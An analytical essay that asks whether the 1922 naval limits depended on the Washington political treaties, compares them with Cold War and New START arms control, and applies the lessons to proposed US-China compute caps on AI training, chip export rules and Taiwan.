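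Geography figures more prominently in the private record. In early 1934 Atherton reported from London that MacDonald would never permit an equal ratio because Japan's fleet was concentrated in the north Pacific while Britain's was spread over many seas. That objection would have applied even if Japan had never invaded Manchuria. The Americans had refused Japan 70 per cent in battleships in 1921 and in heavy cruisers in 1930, so they were unlikely to grant 100. Davis even told the conference that a state of "nonaggression and nonmenace" already existed among the naval signatories, which suggests he was not trying to use Manchuria against Japan. The conquest may have ruled out a smaller increase, to 65 or 70 per cent, but Japan did not ask for one in 1934.

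*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces growing opposition among Japanese naval staff officers from the Washington conference to a "violent collision" over the London treaty, more than a year before Mukden. The collision gave the admirals a constitutional argument against civilian control of the fleet's size, and Ōsumi later removed the officers who lost. The cruiser limits of 1930 also annoyed officers who had tolerated the battleship ratio while they could build other ships.

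Political violence and military spending in Tokyo are harder to separate from events in Manchuria. The attack on Hamaguchi came before the Manchurian campaign, but the army's success there raised its prestige and its budget, and Grew thought the navy wanted to match the army's deeds "in order not to lose caste with the public". He also reported rumours of plots by young officers against the government in November 1934. A minister who proposed another unequal treaty would have had to consider both his own safety and naval leaders who wanted a programme to rival the army's.

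Japan would probably have demanded a better ratio in 1935 even if its army had stayed in Manchuria's railway zone. The conquest of Manchuria helps more to explain why Japan would not compromise, since it strengthened the officers who wanted parity and weakened the diplomats who might have accepted less. The Vinson-Trammell Act also made compromise less likely, because it authorized the United States to build up to its treaty limits, which would reduce Japan's actual relative strength to the treaty ratio.

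Most European rearmament came after Japan's notice and so cannot explain it. But Italy had announced two 35,000-ton battleships in 1934, and France began building in response to both Italy and Germany. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany, which was not a party to the Washington treaty, could build a fleet 35 per cent as large as Britain's. Britain also wanted more cruisers. Davis told the Senate in 1936 that every power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the existing limits and ratios. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) concludes that the system was vulnerable because it left out some naval powers and some types of ship. If Japan had stayed, Britain, the United States and Japan might have made another agreement like the one on cruisers in 1930, but Britain would have needed the right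 to exceed its limits whenever Germany built.

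## Did the naval limits depend on the political treaties?

Japan broke the Nine-Power Treaty in 1931 and in 1934 gave notice that it would end the naval treaty, which may suggest that the naval limits depended on the political settlement. They could have depended on it in three ways. A breach of the Nine-Power Treaty might have legally released the other governments from the limits. The governments might have refused to sign the naval treaty without the political treaties. Or the limits, once signed, might have needed the political treaties to survive.

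### The legal link

The naval treaty has no clause that releases a party because another has broken the Nine-Power Treaty. The naval treaty's preamble, in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives its purposes as general peace and a lighter burden of "competition in armament". The Nine-Power preamble, in "The World and Japan" Database, covers stability in the Far East, China's rights and equal opportunity, and does not mention navies. Hughes had made one agreement depend on another by adding the clause that ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance when the Four-Power Treaty took effect, but he wrote no similar clause for the naval limits.

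The three treaties also had different lifetimes.

| Treaty | Earliest lawful exit | What a party could demand if it was dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Five-Power Treaty | 31 December 1936, with two years' notice | A conference, if it thought its naval security was affected |
| Four-Power Treaty | August 1934, with twelve months' notice | A joint conference on disputes over the islands |
| Nine-Power Treaty | None | Communication with the other parties |

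The naval caps did not legally depend on the Nine-Power Treaty, which took effect almost two years after the caps began to bind the five navies. By 1932, according to Stimson's letter to Borah, published by the U.S. State Department, Norway, Bolivia, Sweden, Denmark and Mexico had joined that treaty. The caps bound none of these countries. A government could also have left the Four-Power Treaty more than two years before the caps could end.

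General international law gave slightly more support to the claim of a legal link. When one party seriously breaks a treaty, the others may usually suspend that treaty, but suspending the Nine-Power Treaty would have helped only Japan. A government may also leave a treaty if the circumstances on which it based its consent have fundamentally changed. Stimson came close to this argument when he wrote that the American naval concessions were "predicated upon" the promises about China, among other things. But he never claimed that the United States was free of the caps, and Article XXI had already provided for changed circumstances. A lawyer might also have defended some extra American battleships as a reprisal for the conquest of Manchuria. No government tried this, and the claim of a legal link fails.

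### The "Washington system"

The people who made the treaties may still have seen them as a single settlement. Capistrano traces this idea to Akira Iriye's *After Imperialism* (1965). Iriye described the conference as an American initiative to replace alliances and spheres of influence with a new order, in which the Four-Power Treaty governed relations among the great powers and the Nine-Power Treaty set their common policy in China. He was trying to explain why Japan turned from military to economic expansion in the 1920s. He covered the conference only in his introduction and wrote before researchers could use the British and Chinese archives.

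In his 1978 account of how the treaties were related, Chihiro Hosoya argued that the United States, Britain and Japan had to settle their relations with one another before they could agree on China, which had a subordinate place in the arrangement. Like Iriye, he focused mainly on Japanese policy after the conference, and he used British archives only for the years after 1926.

In a 1992 encyclopedia entry, Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, described naval disarmament and political co-operation in East Asia as the two pillars of the Washington system. He argued that because the treaties were connected, the breakdown of co-operation in China undermined the naval limits, and that the whole system collapsed between 1926 and 1936.

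Ian Nish could not find the phrase "Washington system" in the British or French archives. He thought the governments had prepared for the conference too hastily and secretly to have a master plan, and he suspected that the idea came from what American officials wrote later. Iriye agreed that nobody used the phrase in the 1920s, but replied that people did speak of the "spirit" of the conference and judged a country's conduct in Asia by it.

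Capistrano's best evidence against Nish comes from Balfour, the head of the British delegation. In his closing speech on 4 February 1922, Balfour described the problem of China, the four-power agreement and the reduction of fleets as three stages of one policy, and said that "one cannot be understood without the other". He wrote to Lloyd George the next day that the treaties were "part of one connected whole". Speakers tend to make large claims in closing speeches, and Balfour was reporting on his own success in the letter. But he made the same argument in public and in private, so he, at least, saw the treaties as connected.

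In 1922 Balfour explained how the agreements fitted together, but he did not say what should happen to the naval limits if one of the other agreements failed. Asada's argument is about that later failure. Capistrano does not cover British opinion after the conference and says little about the naval treaty itself. He relies on other historians when he attributes the system's collapse to the links between the treaties, and his own research is mainly about how the governments reached agreement.

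### Signing the caps without the political treaties

Capistrano uses an idea from the political scientist James Fearon to explain why the governments settled so many subjects at once. Rivals may prefer several possible deals to no deal, but each holds out for the one it likes best. Adding subjects can help, because a government that loses on one can gain on another. In Capistrano's account, the naval treaty promised such large savings that the governments were willing to take up political quarrels they might otherwise have avoided, so the political treaties also depended on the naval limits.

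In the December 1921 bargain, Japan accepted the lower ratio together with the Pacific treaty and the fortifications freeze. This is the strongest evidence that the naval limits depended on a political settlement, but it does not show that Japan would have refused the ratio without the other two agreements. Costlow quotes the reply Katō Tomosaburō received when he consulted senior naval officials in Tokyo. They still regarded 70 per cent as "absolutely mandatory", but they accepted a lower ratio as unavoidable because they thought the conference had to succeed, since Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically". They attached no political condition in the passage Costlow quotes. Katō told colleagues that Japan was so much weaker than Britain and the United States that it would gain by tying them to 10:10:6.

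A navy that reasoned this way might have accepted 60 per cent in return for the *Mutsu* alone. Katō may have used Japanese public opinion to win concessions he wanted but did not need. But Uchida Kōsai had defended the larger settlement to the Privy Council as a way to avoid isolation. At the least, the naval limits would have been much harder to defend in Tokyo if Japan had lost its ally and received nothing in return.

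The Americans needed the Anglo-Japanese alliance to end. The naval limits were popular in the Senate, which approved them 74 to 1, but the senators had already approved the Four-Power Treaty and knew that the alliance was ending. The vote therefore does not show how many would have accepted parity with Britain if Britain had remained Japan's ally. The Shandong settlement also mattered to the limits, because the Senate might have rejected the Four-Power Treaty without it.

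Of the political agreements, the Nine-Power Treaty has the weakest claim to have been necessary for the naval limits. Britain, the United States and Japan announced the ratio on 15 December, when the delegates had agreed only on Root's general principles for China. They did not turn these principles into a treaty until the last week of the conference. Even Capistrano finds that the naval and political talks stopped affecting each other after mid-December. Root's principles helped create the conditions for a deal, but Japan had already endorsed the Open Door many times. The limits probably depended on ending the Anglo-Japanese alliance and on some concession over bases. It is much less likely that they depended on the Nine-Power Treaty, which Japan later broke.

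### The caps after the promises about China failed

The naval limits did not weaken when political co-operation broke down, which suggests that they did not depend on it. Iriye dates the end of the Washington system to December 1926, when Britain adopted its own policy towards the Chinese Nationalists. Little more than three years later, the United States, Britain and Japan extended the caps to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

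| Political commitment | What happened to it | What happened to the caps |
|---|---|---|
| Co-operation among the powers in China | It broke down between 1926 and 1928 | The three largest navies extended them in 1930 |
| Respect for China's territory | Japan broke it in 1931 | They remained in force until the end of 1936 |
| Respect for one another's Pacific islands | It was still in force in 1936 | Japan ended them anyway |

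The naval limits survived the failure of the promises about China and ended while the Four-Power Treaty was intact. This fits poorly with Asada's two pillars but does not refute him. No government could lawfully leave the naval treaty before the end of 1936, so its survival until then shows little about whether the parties still wanted it. Their choices in 1934 are better evidence, because a government had to give notice by the end of that year for the treaty to end in 1936. Japan gave notice, three years after invading Manchuria. The conquest probably made Japan less willing to compromise, though its navy had resented the ratio from the start.

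American policy is better evidence. In 1935 Hull's instructions to his delegates still allowed a treaty with the old ratio, although Japan had occupied Manchuria for four years and showed no sign of leaving. The United States would therefore have kept the limits without a political settlement in China. Japan was unwilling to keep them, but it did not give China as its reason.

Good political relations could not guarantee naval limits either. In the summer of 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to limit cruisers, but they failed to agree on a treaty. The Americans and British had no territorial quarrel, but Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific.

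### Politics, money and the limits

At the Geneva talks, governments negotiated only about weapons, which Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, treats as a separate strategy of arms control. The alternative is to limit weapons and settle political conflicts together, as the delegates did at Washington. Goldman, a political scientist, argues that Cold War theorists took too narrow a view of arms control because they studied only the superpowers and nuclear weapons.

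Her distinction helps explain why the Americans had so little to offer Japan in 1935. In 1921 Hughes could offer a Pacific treaty and a promise about bases in return for a lower ratio, but by 1935 Hull had ruled out any new political agreement. Combining naval and political questions gives negotiators more to trade, though it may not be essential, since the London treaty of 1930 dealt only with navies and the three governments still signed it. But Hamaguchi had no political gains to show his critics at home, and the dispute over the treaty ended badly for its supporters.

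Costlow is much more sceptical about what arms control can achieve. He argues that governments limit weapons after deciding to do so for other reasons, and that treaties do not usually improve relations between hostile powers. He quotes the naval historian John H. Maurer's view that arms control "simply cannot exist in a political vacuum", and cites Asada's finding that Japanese defence policy began to treat war with the United States as inevitable just as the treaty was reducing both fleets.

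Maurer and Maurer give diplomacy more credit. They agree that domestic politics made the governments ready to negotiate, but they think American leadership was also necessary, because British and Japanese leaders feared losing a naval race. Austen Chamberlain, Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, expected the United States to "outstrip us" if the race continued.

If Costlow is right, the caps and the political treaties may have had the same causes without depending on each other. In 1921 all three governments wanted to save money and avoid a quarrel in the Pacific, so they signed both. By 1934 Japan's leaders were willing to risk a quarrel and pay for a larger fleet, so they abandoned the caps and ignored the promises about China. The two would then have failed at about the same time even if neither had supported the other. This is a serious objection to inferring dependence from the order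 of events. Shared causes explain less about the bargain of December 1921, in which Katō asked for particular political concessions to help him accept a particular ratio.

Some writers explain the naval limits mainly by financial pressure. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, describes a Congress that would not have supported a vigorous naval build-up and a secretary of state who worked within that constraint. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates accepted cuts because a naval race would have burdened the economy. Takahashi Korekiyo, Japan's prime minister during the conference, told parliament that its results would let the country spend less on the military and have "a little surplus for the future". If the race was about to end anyway, the limits made little difference, and it hardly matters whether they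 needed political support.

According to a student paper on Global Maritime History, the historian John Ferris argued that the treaty reduced the Royal Navy at the same rate as international naval building would have. This assumes that other countries would have kept building, so it does not support the view that every country was about to stop.

Cruiser building gives a rough idea of what the navies would have done without the caps, because until 1930 they could build as many cruisers as they liked. Japan kept building warships through the 1920s while the United States built very few, so shortage of money did not restrain every navy equally. The comparison is imperfect, since a cruiser cost far less than a battleship and the ban on battleships encouraged navies to build cruisers instead. It still suggests that without the caps the naval race would have slowed more in some countries than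 in others, and might have continued in Japan. The United States would also have had a strong reason to finish the battleships that its yards had nearly completed.

### Are limits possible only when they are unnecessary?

The strategist Colin Gray made a broader case against arms control in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that countries that might fight each other most need limits, but their hostility keeps them from agreeing, while countries that can agree have little reason to fear each other's weapons. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Costlow's employer, cites the book and adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements that its opponents have abandoned.

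The naval caps fit Gray's argument fairly well. They worked in the 1920s, when war was unlikely, and Japan abandoned them in the 1930s, when war was becoming more likely. But it would be wrong to call them unnecessary in 1921. American and Japanese planners were already preparing for war with each other, and shipyards were building the ships they would have used. The treaty also stopped a shipbuilding race that could have made relations worse.

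Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, set less demanding conditions in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961). He thought rivals had to want limits, tension between them had to be low enough for them to negotiate, and they had to accept the military balance the limits would preserve. They did not have to settle all their quarrels. Japan met these conditions in 1921, though many of its officers never accepted the balance. In 1934 it was still willing to negotiate and proposed limits, but it rejected the ratio. The failure of Bull's last condition explains the end of the limits better than the breach of the Nine-Power Treaty does.

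Bull also drew a warning from the naval treaties for negotiators in the nuclear age. Limits on big-gun ships had unintentionally encouraged navies to develop alternatives. A limit can therefore hold while the rivalry moves to other weapons.

More recent work also suggests that hostile countries can agree to limit arms. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, who finds that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. The United States had a new president in 1921, and he needed an answer to Borah's campaign for naval cuts. Japan also changed leaders, after an assassin killed Hara Takashi eight days before the conference opened, but his successor, Takahashi, continued his policy. The American change fits Vaynman's argument better than the Japanese one.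 A War on the Rocks survey of past agreements also finds that governments have controlled arms in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

### Limits between nuclear rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to arms limits in 1972 without ending the Cold War. On 26 May, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each to shoot down incoming missiles, and the two countries later reduced the limit to one site each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

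The two governments were supporting opposite sides in Vietnam. On 8 May Nixon had announced that the United States was mining Haiphong harbour, which Soviet ships used to supply North Vietnam. Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later.

Nixon tried to tie progress on arms to Soviet behaviour elsewhere. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed with Britain and France on access to West Berlin, and at the Moscow summit the two governments also signed a declaration promising restraint towards each other. These agreements made negotiation easier but left most of the rivalry unsettled, including over Vietnam and the Middle East.

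The limits also outlasted the improvement in relations. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the next treaty, SALT II. The treaty never took effect, but both governments largely observed its limits until 1986. The ABM Treaty remained in force until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against missiles from other countries. Its relations with Russia were fairly good at the time.

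*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the ABM Treaty to show that a government can pursue several aims in one agreement. It argues that the Nixon administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage. An official who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union could therefore support the same treaty as a colleague who wanted to make war less likely, and neither had to trust Soviet intentions.

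They could manage with little trust partly because each country's satellites could photograph the other's missile silos, submarine yards and large radars. The ABM Treaty prohibited interfering with these satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, however. The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries added thousands of warheads in the years that followed.

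The United States and the Soviet Union also needed less trust because each had enough weapons, many of them on submarines that were hard to find, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. A small amount of cheating could not change this. The United States credited the Soviet Union with 1,618 land-based launchers, so fifty hidden ones would have added about 3 per cent, and American submarines could still have retaliated.

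A little cheating would have mattered more with battleships. The treaty allowed Japan nine ships of the largest size. Three more would have raised its tonnage by a third and, by the square rule for gunnery battles, its fighting power by 78 per cent. But a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so a navy could not easily have hidden three of them.

The political treaties had a different purpose from satellites. By accepting the caps and the freeze, the United States gave up much of its ability to defend the Philippines or the Open Door by force and relied on Japanese promises instead. The ABM Treaty did not require a comparable sacrifice, because the United States and the Soviet Union both kept the weapons they used to deter an attack. According to a War on the Rocks article on verification, some arms control agreements rest partly on the acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability.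 In 1922 Japan had neither parity with the United States nor the ability to threaten American cities, so the Cold War cases do not prove that the naval caps could have worked without political concessions.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is a harder test because their relations later became much worse. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, four years before the deadline for reaching these limits, and both countries still met them on time. Costlow rightly cites New START as evidence that arms control does not improve political relations, but the treaty also shows that limits can hold for years after relations have collapsed.

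Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and a year later suspended its part in New START's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia said it would continue to observe the treaty's numerical limits, but without inspections and data exchanges the Americans had less evidence that it was doing so. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Like the naval treaty, it outlasted the political relationship in which the governments had signed it, and they failed to replace it.

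### The danger of being watched

When Vladimir Putin announced the suspension in February 2023, he complained that Western governments wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. He may have had other motives, but two political scientists think this kind of fear explains why arms control is rare.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, when both could save money by agreeing on the outcome that an arms race would produce. Each must be able to check that the other is complying, but an inspector who counts weapons may also learn where they are and how to destroy them. A deal is possible only if monitoring can reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing enough to help an attacker. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the rivals continue to arm even though both would prefer a limit they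 could trust.

Weisiger points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to reconcile with security when forces are small. A country with twenty missiles might lose all of them if an enemy learned their locations. The superpowers could accept more scrutiny of their silos because they also had submarines at sea.

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, an arms limit needs enough monitoring to detect cheating, but not so much that it leaves a government vulnerable to attack. A political settlement can make this problem easier to solve. A government that sees little reason for its rival to cheat may accept less monitoring of the rival's forces, and a government that does not expect an attack may allow more monitoring of its own. Political treaties can therefore be useful even when the parties could physically verify a limit. The theory also suggests that governments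 need a settlement more when they cannot rely on satellites or secure retaliation.

Countries could largely check compliance with the battleship limits without exposing military secrets. A naval attaché could learn roughly how many capital ships a country was building without entering the yard, and knowing the number did not help anyone sink them. Checking the ban on fortifications would have required an inspector to examine the defences themselves, which could have helped an attacker. Neither the naval treaty nor the League mandate over the former German islands provided for inspections.

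Japan discouraged foreign visits to those islands, and American officers suspected for years that it was building secret bases there. Later research found little military construction before the late 1930s. Japan might have eased the suspicion by admitting inspectors, but inspections would have shown its most likely enemy how weak the islands' defenses were.

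## Would limits on AI need a political settlement?

The naval treaty of 1922 has become a precedent for proposed limits on artificial intelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to show that governments have accepted ceilings below their existing strength and exchanged lists of what they owned. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. They add that a precedent can show that a measure is feasible but cannot guarantee that it will work.

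Both comparisons are with the naval treaty. The United States and China, which would have to lead any agreement to limit AI, also have quarrels over Taiwan, trade and access to technology, similar to those that led to the other Washington treaties. If the political bargains of 1921 helped make the naval limits possible, limits on AI might need political bargains too.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so the draft sets a compute cap, which limits the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), in a training run. Developers use a vast number of these steps to adjust a model's internal settings. The number of steps is easier to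 measure than a model's future abilities, and more steps have generally produced more capable models.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Smaller training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
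| Holding AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The main limit on training computation is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that amount to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Companies could keep running these models but could do little further training on them.

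The rule on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, register it and put it under monitoring. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. Other rules would restrict research into more efficient training.

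Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Members would use export controls and sanctions against countries that tried to build superintelligence outside the agreement. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the attempt. The proposal would concentrate chips in known places, partly because other governments could disable them more easily there.

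The draft also contains political and economic terms. Access to AI chips would be a reward for joining, since members could usually buy them from one another and outsiders usually could not. The council would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment, because a country might build up its factories and then withdraw.

Taiwan needs special treatment because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. It could make a similar declaration about AI without China having to accept Taiwan as a signatory.

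Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that governments lacked the will to adopt the full agreement. They suggested starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September 2026, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026). At the time, President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two leaders agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred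 name for AI in general.

Trump did not present the AI safety channel with China as a step towards limits. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it leads China by a year or more. He adds, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out a modest agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

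Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that officials still had to settle the details of the channel. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reported that Beijing's account of the meeting included no binding agreement on AI. Trump also said there that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

Trump sounded different in Washington the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details or timetable. Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments had not put this in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's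 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither had explained how it would check compliance.

By late November, the two governments had promised to talk and announced principles, but had not publicly agreed to any limit on AI development. The incident channel, like the consultation clauses of 1922, commits neither government to act, but it could still be useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents gaining access to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government responsible would need a quick way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The channel will work only if both sides know what counts as an incident and who will answer the call.

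### Chips and trade

The United States was tightening its export controls on chips while it discussed AI with China. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies operating there.

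The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the main threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than that. An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 47 times the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. On their assumptions about speed, a company using just under the threshold could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days. The rule is meant to keep China behind and does not limit what American companies may train.

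There is little public evidence that either government has made co-operation on AI conditional on trade or Taiwan. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* lists the AI agreements in an eight-point package with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of earlier trade arrangements, but mentions no condition linking AI to the other items. Beijing has been more explicit within the trade talks, where it linked larger purchases of American farm products to reciprocal tariff cuts, as VOA reported before the Shenzhen meeting.

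The subjects are nevertheless hard to keep apart. Bessent handles both trade and the AI dialogue, and his department helped write the new chip rule. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the September truce left tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions for the next trade round. Any negotiation over a compute cap would have to deal with chips, which are already on that agenda.

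### Allies and suppliers

Scher and colleagues propose a cap on each training run, not on a country's total, so two allies could not lawfully combine their allowances to train a larger model. The cap therefore would not quite recreate the American worry about combined British and Japanese fleets. A closer analogy to the Anglo-Japanese alliance is a third country that rents out its chips or supplies the means to make more.

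According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the United States tightened its chip controls on China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy these chips, but they appeared able to rent time on them in neighbouring countries. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this.

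American and Chinese companies could use the same route to escape a joint cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A two-power agreement would therefore need commitments from others much sooner than the naval treaty did, since no other country in 1922 could have built a leading battle fleet in two years.

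A few governments could do a great deal to enforce a cap on AI if they were willing, because a few companies control key parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and two or three companies supply most of the special memory that AI chips use.

But most of these suppliers are in countries friendly to the United States. Beijing might fear that if the agreement broke down, they would keep supplying American companies and cut off Chinese ones. This is closer to the American worry of 1921, except that China would be the one facing a combination of other countries. Suppliers could promise to treat both countries equally, but Washington would then lose much of its leverage over China.

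The suppliers would also want something in return. The Netherlands, which was left out of the Four-Power Treaty, would start outside the proposed Executive Council too. Countries that host data centres would want to keep that business. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would leave the United States with less to offer those countries.

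### What the cap leaves out

Better training methods could let developers build more capable models under the same compute cap, much as a base at Guam would have made the American fleet more effective without adding ships. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous amount each year. At that rate, after four years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start.

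If only one country improved its training methods, equal limits would soon become very unequal. A year of such progress would triple what that country could do with the same computation. By comparison, under the naval planners' rule, the voyage to Guam cut the American fleet's strength by about a third. The draft's restrictions on research are therefore the nearest equivalent to the fortifications freeze.

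Limits on AI research would also be hard to check, as the freeze was. Large data centres use a lot of power and are difficult to hide, but a new training method can be a few pages of mathematics. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. They think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. A government might still suspect its rival of continuing in secret, and political tension would increase the suspicion.

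Even when nobody is training new models, a country with more chips can run more copies of the models it already has, for business, cyber operations or military planning. The draft would let the council limit the world's annual production of AI chips so that no member could stockpile enough to leave the agreement suddenly. If the council set such a limit, members would have to decide how to divide the supply. That could cause a quarrel like the one over the 5:5:3 ratio, which an equal limit on training runs avoids.

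The danger of a sudden exit is much greater than it was with battleships. Under the same assumptions about speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours and 10²⁶ in about twelve days. A navy needed years to build a battleship, and the 1922 treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal. A government that expected to have only days to respond would want inspectors on site and a way to shut down the chips.

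If each government relied on being able to disable the other's data centres, it would object if the other moved them underground or put them behind air defences. The two might also have to agree to leave them exposed, as Japan and the United States agreed in Article XIX to leave their islands weakly defended. Military officers would probably dislike this as much as American admirals disliked the freeze on fortifications.

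### Taiwan and the Open Door

Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, is the closest analogy today to China's place in the 1922 settlement, although access to markets and to the benefits of AI also matters.

Taiwan would affect a compute cap more directly than Manchuria affected the naval limits. Japan's conquest of Manchuria changed how other governments saw its intentions, but it didn't add battleships to any fleet. A Chinese takeover of Taiwan, or a war that wrecked the island's factories, would change who could make the chips that inspectors were supposed to count. The United States would then have reason to doubt the cap even if no company had broken the limit on training.

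Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for Taiwan that avoids the question of who rules it. That is probably wise, since neither Beijing nor Washington could easily settle the question in an agreement about computers. The negotiators of 1922 similarly left China's boundaries undefined, which helped everyone sign but made room for the later dispute over Manchuria.

Inspections would raise the question of Taiwan's status anyway. Taiwan would have to open its most valuable factories to a body whose decisions Beijing could veto. It might reasonably fear that inspectors would learn things useful to an attacker, the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control generally. China might object to any procedure that treated Taiwan as a separate government.

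Beijing could also ask the United States to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence. American officials have long said only that the United States "does not support" it, and by China's account Trump repeated that formula in Shenzhen. The stronger statement might look like an easy way to get China to agree to a cap, since the United States would not have to give up any chips. But Taiwan would bear most of the burden of a bargain made by two other governments. Wellington Koo objected to the same kind of bargain on China's behalf at Washington.

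Access to chips would be easier to trade. Under the draft, China could normally buy American AI chips once both countries had joined, which would undo much of current American policy. Trump wants to sell China only "older chips", and has said he would not mind selling it none. In his cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours sales, while Bessent is more cautious.

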